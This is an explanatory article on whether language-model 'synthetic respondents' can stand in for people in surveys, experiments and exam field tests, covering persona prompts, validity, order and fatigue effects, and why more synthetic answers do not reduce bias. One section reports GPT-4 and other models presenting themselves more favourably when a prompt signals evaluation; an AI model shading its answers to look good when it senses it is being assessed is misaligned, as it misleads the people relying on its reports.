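# Can AI systems replace human participants in tests and surveys?

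## What is a synthetic respondent, and whom would it replace?

A synthetic respondent is a large language model that a researcher has instructed to answer survey questions as if it were a person. A group of synthetic respondents is called a synthetic sample. Social scientists began building these samples in 2022 with GPT-3, and companies now sell them to market researchers. Synthetic respondents might replace poll respondents, participants in psychology and economics experiments, and students who try out new exam questions before those questions count. To replace those students, the model has to be an AI examinee that answers as a human test taker would, including by making mistakes.

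Suppose a polling firm wants to know what Americans think of price rises in an emergency. It borrows a question from a well-known study of fairness, about a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. The possible answers are completely fair, acceptable, unfair and very unfair. The firm can ask 1,000 randomly chosen adults, or it can write 1,000 short descriptions of Americans and give a language model each description together with the question. Either way, it gets a spreadsheet with 1,000 rows and columns for age, sex, education, party and answer. The dispute is over whether the model's answers can be interpreted in the same way as people's answers.

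### How a synthetic answer is made

The firm starts with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as, such as "You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio, you finished high school, you lean Republican." The traits can come from a real person who took part in an earlier survey, which Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, called a popular method in mid-2025. The firm can also draw traits at random from census proportions, which requires no individual records. Some personas are much less detailed. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave each participant only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson".

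Next comes the question with its answer options, usually followed by an instruction to reply with one option only.

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word that could come next, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. For the woman from Ohio, they might be 70% for "unfair", 20% for "very unfair" and 10% for "acceptable", and a single draw determines which answer goes into the spreadsheet. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the software picks the most likely answer almost every time.

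The draw is optional if the researcher can see the probabilities. Aher and colleagues read them off directly. With *s* for the prompt and *c₁* to *cₖ* for the permitted answers, the probability of answer *i* is

p(*cᵢ* | *s*) / Z, where Z = p(*c₁* | *s*) + … + p(*cₖ* | *s*).

Z is the chance that the model produces a permitted answer. If it is well below 1, the prompt is unclear and needs rewording. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts before looking at any outcomes, so that they could not choose wording that favoured the finding they hoped for. The remaining probabilities are the shares each answer would approach if the draw were repeated endlessly.

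Researchers who cannot see the probabilities repeat the question instead. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) did this with the snow shovel question in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They gave GPT-4 six one-line personas, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and asked about price rises to $16, $20, $40 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations at temperature 1. Left-leaning personas always judged the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair, while conservative and libertarian personas judged it less harshly. Steeper rises were generally judged more harshly. In the original 1986 study, about 82% of a Canadian sample called the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair. But in about half of the combinations, GPT-4 gave the identical answer all 100 times.

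Finally, the firm calculates the share of respondents who gave each answer, as it would in a survey of people. If necessary, it first gives more weight to the kinds of respondent that are underrepresented in the sample. A shortcut is to skip personas and ask the model directly what percentage of a population would choose each option.

Each of these steps involves a choice that can change the result, so "the model's opinion of snow shovels" is not a well-defined quantity. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a simulated response is meaningful only together with the configuration that produced it.

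### Richer personas, retrained models and pools

A few demographic traits leave out most of what makes one 52-year-old differ from another. A prompt can include more about a person, such as the transcript of a long interview or their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. A synthetic respondent built this way from one real person is called a digital twin. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports on a synthetic survey for which Pew Research Center used digital twins. Adding information does not reliably help. In a September 2026 comparison, it improved individual predictions for some models and seemed to worsen them for others.

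Fine-tuning changes the model and doesn't require changing the prompt. The researcher trains the model further on human data, such as people's recorded choices in psychology experiments, until its probabilities move closer to theirs. Developers have already fine-tuned nearly every commercial model to be helpful and inoffensive, and that training may affect how well the model imitates people who are unhelpful or offensive. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* by comparing versions of six open-source models with and without such training.

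A researcher can also spread the personas across several different models, in the hope that the models' errors differ and partly cancel out. If the models were trained on much the same text, their errors are more alike and cancel less.

### Where the idea came from

Four papers set the terms of the debate within a year. Aher and colleagues posted the first version of theirs in August 2022 and called their procedure a Turing Experiment. It tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants in a known study, whereas Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can convince a judge that it is one person. The largest GPT models they used reproduced the results of three classic studies: the ultimatum game, in which people accept or reject an offered share of a sum of money; a study of "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but easily misread; and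 a variation on Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. In the fourth study, participants estimated obscure quantities. Real people's guesses vary widely, but most of the participants simulated with ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right figure, even for the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" a month later. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and compared the vote it predicted for each person with the vote that person had reported. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.94. They argued that GPT-3, given the right description, reproduces the spread of answers typical of many different groups rather than having one uniform slant.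 They called this property algorithmic fidelity. They also had GPT-3 predict a twelfth survey answer from eleven others, and had human raters try to tell its texts from people's.

The headline correlation needs careful interpretation because the backstories included party and ideology, which are nearly enough to predict a committed partisan's vote. Among political independents in 2020, the correlation was about 0.02, so GPT-3's predictions were useless for the voters whose choice a pollster would most want to know.

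The economist John Horton released the first draft of the snow shovel paper in January 2023 as its sole author. The *Homo silicus* of its title is a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists assume a budget and preferences for *Homo economicus* and deduce its behavior. They can also describe a budget and preferences to a language model and observe how it responds. Horton and colleagues therefore consider these simulations closer to theory than to data, and hold that the results still need to be confirmed with real people.

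In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (July 2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios, such as stealing a parking space or yelling at a server, from very immoral to very moral, after showing it 16 rated examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. This means GPT-3.5 ranked the scenarios much as the typical rater did, but the correlation doesn't measure how much raters disagree with one another. They wrote that any one model "can act as only a single participant", because it tends to collapse many people's judgments into the most common one. They concluded that models would probably never fully replace participants but might be useful at particular stages of research.

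### Four uses, and the evidence each one needs

"Replace" covers several quite different plans, and a result that justifies one of them may be irrelevant to the next.

In full replacement, researchers use no human participants and treat the synthetic answers as the finding. This requires the most evidence, because they must show that the model's answers match human ones for the same population, question and analysis. Anyone who had those human answers would have little need for the model, so in practice researchers show a match somewhere else and assume that it carries over. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that no amount of such evidence can rule out systematic error in the new setting. They conclude that the approach is unsuitable for confirmatory research, where a study is meant to settle whether a hypothesis holds.

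Piloting requires much less of the model. A researcher tests a draft questionnaire on synthetic respondents to find confusing items, or uses them to compare twenty versions of an experiment and picks the most promising one to run with people. If the model's responses are misleading, the human study will usually show it. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, judged models already good enough for this use. Supporting it requires evidence that a synthetic pilot catches the faults a human pilot would have caught. But if a researcher drops a good design because the model did not react to it, no human data will correct the mistake.

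A third plan is to have the model guess the missing answers of people who were surveyed but skipped a question or never replied. If the model's guesses match the answers of people who did respond, that is only weak support for the plan, since those who didn't respond may differ from them. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, show that correcting for nonresponse requires a full list of everyone invited, a record of who replied, the repliers' answers, and two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same known characteristics, whether a person replies is unrelated to the answer they would have given. The second is that every kind of person had some chance of replying. When they broke the first assumption in simulated data, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time.

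A model can also supplement a human sample instead of replacing it. Several hundred people answer, the model predicts answers for them and for many others, and the researcher uses the real answers to measure the model's error and subtract it. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models*, derive estimators of this kind for experiments that stay unbiased even when the predictions are poor. The researcher still needs evidence that the human sample represents the population of interest and that the predictions track real answers closely enough to justify the effort.

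All four plans treat the model's output as information about people. Psychologists also give questionnaires and experiments to models to learn about the models themselves. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, and Horton and colleagues separate the two projects because their standards of success differ. Resemblance to humans matters only when the output is used to learn about people. GPT-4's correct answer about the melting point of aluminium, mentioned earlier, is a success as a test of its chemistry but a failure as a forecast of what a thousand members of the public would guess.

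### Validity, reliability and two kinds of error

Validity is how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of scores or answers, so a questionnaire or model is not valid in itself. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, a paper from a company that builds synthetic populations, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) give the example of a synthetic survey that correctly estimates the share of residents in favour of a new data centre but does not establish who the supporters are, what would change their minds, or whether they would sign a petition. In the companion paper, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that checking synthetic answers against other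 survey answers tests the wrong thing, because most organisations that commission synthetic research want to know what people will do.

A construct is the attribute that a test or scale is meant to measure, such as reading ability. Nobody can observe reading ability directly, so testers infer it from answers to questions about a passage. If a pupil can answer a question without reading the passage because she already knows the subject, the question measures something else. The problem is worse for a synthetic respondent, because it is open to philosophical dispute whether a model that fills in a work engagement scale has any engagement to measure.

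Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across repetitions, items or raters. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable. Test makers want as much reliability as they can get when they test people, but more can be worse with synthetic respondents because it can make them less like people. Chidichimo and colleagues compared answers to personality items that were repeated word for word. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases. Of the nine models tested in 2026, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 54% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 99%. Gemma was the more reliable of the two, but its figure was further from the human one.

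Sampling error is the chance error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. A second sample of 1,000 adults would give a slightly different share who object to the more expensive shovel. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is at most 0.98/√*n*, or about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. Weighting makes the margins in real surveys somewhat wider. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June survey lists 3,488 respondents and a margin of plus or minus 1.8 points, and the *Methodology* for its August survey lists 5,166 respondents and a margin of plus or minus 1.6 points.

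Bias is systematic error that does not shrink as more answers come in. Human surveys have bias too. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals and dropouts, is 3%, and if the people who join survey panels differ from everyone else in ways that weighting misses, a larger panel will not help. Synthetic samples add their own source of bias. Tigre and Souto split a synthetic panel's error into three parts: the wrong people, wrong answers for the right people, and random noise, which is the only part that shrinks as the panel grows.

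In an invented example, a company wants to know what share of its customers would buy a new product. One customer in five is young and urban, and 40% of this group would buy it, compared with 20% of the others, so the true figure is 24%. The synthetic panel is half young and urban, and the model predicts that 60% of that group would buy, though it is right about the others. The panel's estimate is therefore 40%. Of the 16 points of error, 6 come from having too many young urban customers in the panel and 10 from the model overstating how many of them would buy. Reweighting the panel to match the true mix of customers lowers the estimate to 28%. The remaining 4 points of error come from the model's overstatement, and adding more personas would not remove them.

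## What would be gained if no person had to answer?

Surveying people has become expensive and, in some places, unreliable, so a company might want a synthetic panel even if it knew the panel's estimates would be a few points off.

### Cheaper, faster and never a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, estimated the cost of having a model fill in whole social surveys, one question per prompt. For the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, about a million answers on behalf of 3,986 people would cost at least $470 with GPT-6 Astra, $465 with Gemini 3.8 Flash or $2,473 with Claude Fable 5. At the GPT-6 price, each person's 250 or so answers would cost about 12 cents. By comparison, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people $1.25 for a five-minute survey. Pew Research Center offered each respondent to its August 2026 survey between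 $5 and $20, or more than $25,000 in total for the 5,166 who answered.

The 12-cent figure somewhat understates the cost of using the model. Each prompt in Li and colleagues' estimate contains a real respondent's profile and some of that person's answers to other questions, and someone had to pay for the human survey that collected them.

Pew kept its survey open for a week and sent up to two email reminders. A synthetic sample needs no reminders and has no refusals, which are a large problem for human panels. Most refusals happen before the survey begins. Pew's cumulative response rate of 3% is the product of four rates: 12% responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active in August, and 92% of the active members Pew contacted completed the survey. However, whatever a model has learned from past surveys still comes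 from the people who took part in them.

Online opt-in panels recruit quickly by taking anyone who signs up, but some people answer at random to collect the reward. In a November 2024 survey of 11,114 such respondents, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social network that Mercer had made up, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four. A commercial screening system flagged nearly half of the sample. Political pollsters sometimes keep only the respondents they can find in voter records, but doing so here made the data worse. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions rose from 7% to 12%, partly because people who withheld their name and address were less likely to be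 bogus than people who gave them.

Other respondents let a chatbot answer for them. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey about drones and privacy on two recruitment platforms and recorded what participants copied and pasted. These records, together with participants' admissions, suggested that 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a chatbot. On those figures, researchers who recruit on Mechanical Turk are already paying people for answers that mostly come from chatbots, without knowing which model wrote them or what prompt it received.

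Contamination is a good argument against Mechanical Turk and a weaker one for synthetic samples. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use. Mercer considers panels recruited offline by random sampling generally immune to bogus respondents. Contaminated panels also make substitution harder to justify, because researchers need to check a synthetic sample against a human panel's answers to the same questions. If chatbots wrote many of those answers, the synthetic sample may look accurate because it resembles another model.

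### Pupils, patients and painful questions

Exam boards try out new questions on students, a step called field testing. The students spend time on work that earns them no marks, and any of them can memorise or photograph a question that the board wants to keep secret. An AI examinee that runs on the board's own computers avoids both problems. If the board sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, it has to trust the company not to keep them.

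Patients often fill in the same questionnaire repeatedly so that doctors can follow their symptoms. Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024) report in *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent* that completion rates for such questionnaires can be as low as 48%. To make answering less tedious, they used ChatGPT and GPT-3 to write 178 rewordings of eight questions about depression, kept 67 after a psychologist's review, and had an animated character ask a selection every day for two weeks. Participants found the reworded questions less repetitive, and their answers agreed with a standard depression scale about as well as answers to the original questions did. This use of AI still relies on patients to answer, because only they know how they felt that day.

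Some questions can hurt the people who answer them. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023), writing in *Science*, suggested using models to study topics such as online sexual predators, where researchers could simulate both predator and victim without traumatising anyone. The ethical case is strong, but because researchers avoid asking people these questions, they have few human answers to check the simulation against.

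### What tiredness does to people's answers

Fatigue burdens respondents and makes their answers less accurate. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, measured it among some 5,600 people, most of them women, in a trial of cash transfers in rural Liberia and Malawi. The interviews lasted about two and a half hours and covered 19 topics, most of them grouped into three blocks that the researchers put in random order. Some people reached the questions about household assets half an hour later than others did, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question from fresher and more tired respondents.

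An extra hour reduced the number of things people listed in reply to open-ended questions, such as gifts of money they had made in the past month, by between 26% and 64%. The effect was smaller when the interviewer read out a list of foods or purchases and asked about each one. The chance of a yes then fell by 10% to 19% per extra hour in the categories with a clear effect. Savings, loans and durable goods showed no clear effect. Total reported food spending fell by 25%. The hourly figures extrapolate a little, since the reordering moved a question by about half an hour at most.

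One explanation is satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to get past the question instead of one's best answer. A woman who has noticed that each "yes" brings three more questions may start saying "no". Jeong and colleagues looked for this in shorter phone interviews with people who knew the questionnaire from many earlier rounds. If these people had only wanted to avoid follow-up questions, they would have said "no" from the start, and a question's position would not have affected their answers. It did, so mental effort probably matters too. But people also left out things that are easy to remember, which fits satisficing better than failing memory.

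In Ghana, *Are we done yet?* found that moving a household member one place down the list reduced that person's reported activities by 2.2%. But a similar experiment with Kenyan farmers, which Jeong and colleagues cite, found no effect of survey time on the answers.

The evidence on fatigue in exams is harder to interpret. Ackerman and Kanfer (2009), in *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, had 239 first-year university students sit versions of the SAT, an American college admission test, that lasted three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. Every student sat all three, in varied order so that no length benefited from coming last. Students reported more tiredness the longer they worked, but average scores were higher on the longer tests than on the shortest. Personality, interests and motivation were better predictors of how tired a student felt than test length was. Jensen,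 Berry and Kummer (2013), in *Investigating the effects of exam length on performance and cognitive fatigue*, also found better performance on longer exams in an undergraduate biology course.

A practice effect could explain such results. People get better at a type of question by answering it, and a longer test gives them more practice. Students may also try harder when they know that a long test is coming. Either way, how tired students say they feel is a poor guide to how their scores have changed.

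A question is harder at the end of a long exam than at the beginning. Because a score for a whole test mixes early and late questions, measuring the effect of position requires comparing the same question in different places. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2023) does this with the records of 15 million Brazilian students. Brazil's college admission exam takes ten hours over two days, and each student receives at random one of four booklets that contain the same questions in different orders. Moving a question one place later lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.08 percentage points, which adds up to 7.1 points over the 90 questions of a testing day. For comparison, the average student answers only 34.3% of the questions correctly.

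This is called an item position effect, where an item is a single question in a test or survey. Fatigue may not be the only cause. Reyes could not distinguish declining attention from declining motivation, and students who ran out of time and guessed would produce the same pattern.

### The claim that models do not get tired

In their *Science* article, Grossmann and colleagues wrote that models can respond under a wider range of conditions than people can, because people have a "limited attention span, response bias, or habituation". They did not mention tiredness, and the two-page article is an opinion piece that reports no experiment. The University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, announced the article under the headline *AI could replace humans in social science research*. In *Beyond the hype*, an article for general readers, Grossmann wrote that AI systems "can work non-stop", but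 he was comparing them with human researchers who monitor society, and he also wrote that models "are not human stand-ins". None of the three texts offers evidence that AI can serve as a tireless research participant, though a reader who combines these remarks could get that impression.

The claim that a model does not tire is still literally true, because answering a question does not change its internal settings. But the claim means little under the usual procedure. Li and colleagues describe one question per prompt as the prevailing practice, so most synthetic respondents answer each item of a 60-item survey as the first question in a new prompt.

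A synthetic sample that answers each question in a separate prompt cannot reproduce the effect of earlier questions on later answers, which occurs in people even when they are alert. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a September 1997 Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. When the question about Clinton came first, 50% of respondents called him honest, and when it came after the question about Gore, 57% did. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

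Kang put pairs of questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and kept its first answer in the conversation while it answered the second. With a persona prompt, the model's answer probabilities were close to 0 or 100% for seven of eight question pairs. Changing the question order sometimes reversed an answer completely, and swapping the labels on the answer options also changed several results. A shift like Clinton's seven points cannot appear when the simulated respondents all give the same answer. This was a pilot with one small model, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies use for synthetic surveys.

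### Order effects that people do not share

Models also react to the order of the answer options, often more strongly than people do. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted the average answers of models built on the small Phi-3-mini towards the later options, by about 0.20 on a normalised scale. Such effects are generally modest in human surveys. Kang also cites an 18-model study of World Values Survey questions in which almost all the models favoured the last option. But in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured the first option, about five times as strongly in some test conditions as in others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, treats the size of option-order bias as well established and its direction as disputed. The direction is hard to determine partly because a model may favour the letter A wherever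 it appears, which looks like a preference for the first option if A always comes first.

Recent models are often less affected by the order of the options, though not reliably so. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), an October study of how readily models change their answers, found an average advantage of only 2.1 points for the first option. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with answers that moved 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words and 23.3 points towards the last option when it had to say yes or no. A researcher who measured the bias in one format and used that measurement to correct answers in the other would increase the bias.

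A small average effect can also hide many changed answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions that included an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order of the options instead of averaging over three changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by 0.21 points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and choosing "unknown" when only the position of the options changed. These switches hardly affect an estimate for the whole test, but they would matter to anyone studying a particular question.

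Survey researchers already counter order bias by shuffling the answer options. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for synthetic surveys, automatically shuffles both questions and options. Shuffling cancels the bias on average, but it does not create an opinion where a model has none. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting for order and labels moved models' answers closer to an even split among the options, which means that some of what had looked like opinion in those models was a reaction to the format.

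*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) compares this behaviour to satisficing. Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers, then reordered the options or reversed the question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models were more stable. The comparison is a useful warning that a correct-looking answer may rest on a shortcut. It doesn't extend to fatigue, because people satisfice more as a survey goes on, whereas Llama classified each paper separately.

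### Does a model drift over a long questionnaire?

A researcher can put a whole questionnaire into one prompt or one long conversation, so that each answer follows the earlier ones. Length might then matter even without tiredness, because the model has to take into account more and more text, and models do not use all parts of a long text equally well. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) summarises several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models answered more accurately when the relevant document came early or late in the prompt. In a long questionnaire, a persona prompt at the beginning could therefore influence later answers more than the synthetic respondent's answer to item 25 does.

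The closest evidence on questionnaires comes from personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4 described itself more favorably as the number of questions in a prompt grew. Rewording every item so that agreeing meant having more of the trait did not remove the bias. It still averaged 0.76 points on the answer scale, or 1.15 standard deviations of human scores, which is roughly the distance from an average person to someone who outscores seven people in eight. Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 showed the bias too. The models seem to respond to signs that someone is evaluating them, and these signs are clearer when a prompt contains twenty personality questions instead of one.

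So length affects the answers, but the effect does not resemble fatigue. A tired person gives shorter and more careless answers, while GPT-4 described an increasingly admirable character. Longer prompts can also help. When Li and colleagues put several related questions into one prompt, with the easier ones first, the four models they tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1, generally predicted real people's answers more accurately.

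These studies varied how many questions a prompt contained, but they did not track how errors change from item 1 to item 60, and the personality results come from models that are now more than two years old. No study seems to have run a counterpart to the experiment in Liberia and Malawi. A current model would answer a long questionnaire in one conversation, with the blocks in random order, and researchers would compare its answers at each position with those of people who received the same order. Until then, it is safe to assume that models show no fatigue across separate prompts, but that assumption remains untested for long conversations.

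### Should an estimate include the tiredness?

If models really do answer item 60 as if it were item 1, whether that is an advantage depends on what the exam board wants to know, as an invented example shows.

An exam has 60 equally hard questions. A rested student has a 70% chance of answering any of them correctly, but fatigue lowers that chance steadily to 58% by question 60. An AI examinee that predicts rested students perfectly gives 70% for every question, so the exam board expects an average score of 42. With fatigue, students average 64% over the whole exam, which is a score of 38.4. If the pass mark is 40, the board wrongly expects the average student to pass.

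The AI examinee may be better than the human data if the board is instead collecting questions for many future exams. Suppose the board tries out two questions on real students, putting question A fifth and question B last. Rested students would get A right 66% of the time and B 70%. In these positions, students get A right about 65% of the time and B 58%, so B looks harder although it is easier. The AI examinee would rank the two correctly. A human field test in which half the students received the questions in reverse order would also rank them correctly, and it would measure the position effect, which the AI examinee cannot do.

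Subtracting 12 points from the AI examinee's 70% for question 60 gives the right average but doesn't show how students differ. Suppose half the students lose only 4 points by the end and the other half lose 20. The average loss is still 12, but two students who know equally much, one from each half, have chances of 66% and 50% on the last question, which has become partly a test of stamina.

Real students differ in stamina. Reyes found that the performance of students from poorer families declined more as the Brazilian exam went on. In his simulation, halving the length of the exam narrowed the score gap between richer and poorer students by 26% to 29% and made the answers up to 95% better at predicting later outcomes such as wages. If the board wants to measure knowledge, an estimate that excludes stamina comes closer to doing so. But stamina also matters to colleges and employers. Among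 students of equal ability, one standard deviation more stamina went with 5.4% higher wages early in their careers, compared with 15.4% for one standard deviation more ability.

The choice is easier for a survey about food spending, because researchers want to know what the household actually spent, and a rested person's answer is closer to that than a tired person's. But tired answers make the model harder to check. If an extra hour of interview lowers reported spending by 25%, a model that gave the correct figure would look a third too high compared with people's answers, and a researcher who adjusted the model to match them would make it underreport.

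## Does asking a model thousands of times add information?

A polling firm can ask GPT-6 Astra its snow shovel question 10,000 times for about $5. The firm then knows very precisely how the model tends to answer, but little more about Americans than it did after the first few hundred answers.

### What a repeated run samples

If the firm interviews another 1,000 randomly chosen adults, it learns new people's opinions, but running the same personas through the model again only draws more answers from the same probabilities. If those probabilities average 70% for "unfair", the synthetic share will settle at 70%, regardless of how many Americans actually hold that view.

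Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, used repeated sampling to estimate the make-up of the imaginary population behind a model's answers, which they call the silicon population. They told GPT-3.5 to draw a random sample of 200 people from the 2020 population of the United States, did this 30 times, and averaged the results. Black people were overrepresented, making up 21% of one sample compared with 12% of the census. A thousand more samples would have made the estimate of the model's figure more precise, but wouldn't have brought it closer to the census.

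Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give the arithmetic. Let θ be the true share of people who would say yes, μ the share that the model's answers would approach if the firm asked forever, and *ȳ* the share in *n* independent synthetic answers. The error *ȳ* − θ is the sum of two parts, *ȳ* − μ and μ − θ. The first part is chance and averages zero over many runs, so the cross term disappears when the sum is squared:

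mean squared error = (μ − θ)² + σ²/*n* = bias² + variance/*n*

Here σ² is the variance of a single synthetic answer, which is at most 0.25 for a yes/no question. Collecting ten times as many answers cuts the second term to a tenth but doesn't change the first term, which does not contain *n*.

Suppose people split evenly on a yes/no question and the model's share of yes answers is 6.7 points too high. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points and the 95% margin of error that the firm would report if it treated the synthetic answers as answers from people.

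| Answers | Typical error, synthetic | Reported margin, synthetic | Typical error, random sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | ±9.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | ±3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | ±1.0 | 0.5 |

A random sample of *m* people has a mean squared error of 0.25/*m*. Setting this equal to 0.067² gives *m* = 0.25/0.067², or about 56. On this question, unlimited synthetic answers are about as accurate as answers from 56 randomly sampled people.

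The 6.7 points come from a test in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). The average error on 16 political questions went from 6.8 to 6.7 points when the number of simulated Americans increased from 500 to 5,000. The figure of 56 is only an illustration, since many of the questions had more than two options and some errors were much larger than others. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a model with the same average error but more uneven errors would be equivalent to fewer people.

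### How many people is a model worth?

Researchers can't measure a model's bias on a new question without the human answers it is meant to replace. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate the typical size of the bias from questions people have already answered. In their example, the true share is 40% and the model's share is 60%. With six or fewer synthetic answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes the true share. They look for the largest number of synthetic answers that still gives an interval likely to contain the truth.

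For each old question, the researchers build an interval from the first *k* synthetic answers. They make it wider than usual to allow for bias, roughly as if the model had given only half as many answers. They then raise *k* until the intervals miss the human average on more than 2.5% of the questions. They use 2.5% even though the target is 5%, because the human average is itself an estimate and comparing against it detects only about half of the misses. The model is worth half as many people as the largest *k* that stays within the 2.5% limit.

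They compare the model to a call centre that routes each call at random to one of a few dozen real people. Someone who calls 10,000 times learns exactly what those people think, but nothing about anyone else.

The method assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, so its guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar topics. The 95% is also an average over questions and may not hold for any particular one. With few old questions, even the average could fall below 95%, by up to √(2/*m*) for *m* old questions. That is about 9 points for the 231 old questions in each trial on opinion questions. In practice, coverage was close to the target or better.

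Huang and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o did best, providing about as much information as 58 people would. On 412 school mathematics questions, the models had to predict the share of pupils who would answer correctly, and each provided only as much information as around 20 pupils or fewer.

Newer models are still in the same range. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, December 2026) tests sixteen models by extending the calculation that gave 56 above to many questions. It divides the average variance of one person's answer by the model's average squared error. On 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, the models were worth between 6 and 23 people, with GPT-6 Astra at 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 23. On 250 poll questions asked in October and November 2026, after all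 the models had been trained, they were worth between 7 and 49. These polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

GPT-4o's 58 and Fable's 23 do not show that models have become worse. Huang and colleagues estimated average sentiment among Americans, whereas Bang and colleagues estimated the share of people choosing each option in many countries. Their formulas also differ, and on the older surveys the Huang formula typically gives little more than half the figure that the Bang formula does.

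A model's average performance across questions is also a poor guide to its performance on any one question. The tenth of questions on which Fable did worst accounted for half of its total squared error. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Fable was as informative as answers from 345 people, possibly because its training data included the published results.

Bang and colleagues also found that averaging two runs of the same model raised the number of people it was worth by only 1% to 3%. Adding a second, different model raised it by a median of 2.7%. If the sixteen models had made unrelated errors, together they would have been worth 207 people, but the best combination was worth 25. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

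### Why the margin of error misleads

The usual margin of error covers only the variance term. That is often the larger part of the error for a random sample of people, but it is close to zero for a big synthetic sample. Collecting more synthetic answers can therefore make the interval more likely to miss the truth. Hou and Wang calculate that when the true share is 45% and the model's share is 50%, a 95% interval contains the truth 81.4% of the time with 100 synthetic answers and 10.9% of the time with 1,000.

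P-values have the same problem. Suppose real men and women hold identical views, but the model's answers are yes 50% of the time for male personas and 52% for female ones. With 1,000 answers per group, a standard test gives p = 0.37. With 10,000 per group, it gives p = 0.005, and the firm reports a gender gap that exists only in the model.

The reported margin of error can be too narrow even for estimating the model's own average answer. If 100 personas answer 100 times each, the firm has 10,000 answers but only 100 personas. Suppose differences between personas account for 0.10 of a total variance of 0.25. Hou and Wang's formula for repeated draws then gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. A formula that treats the answers as if they came from 10,000 separate respondents gives 0.5 points.

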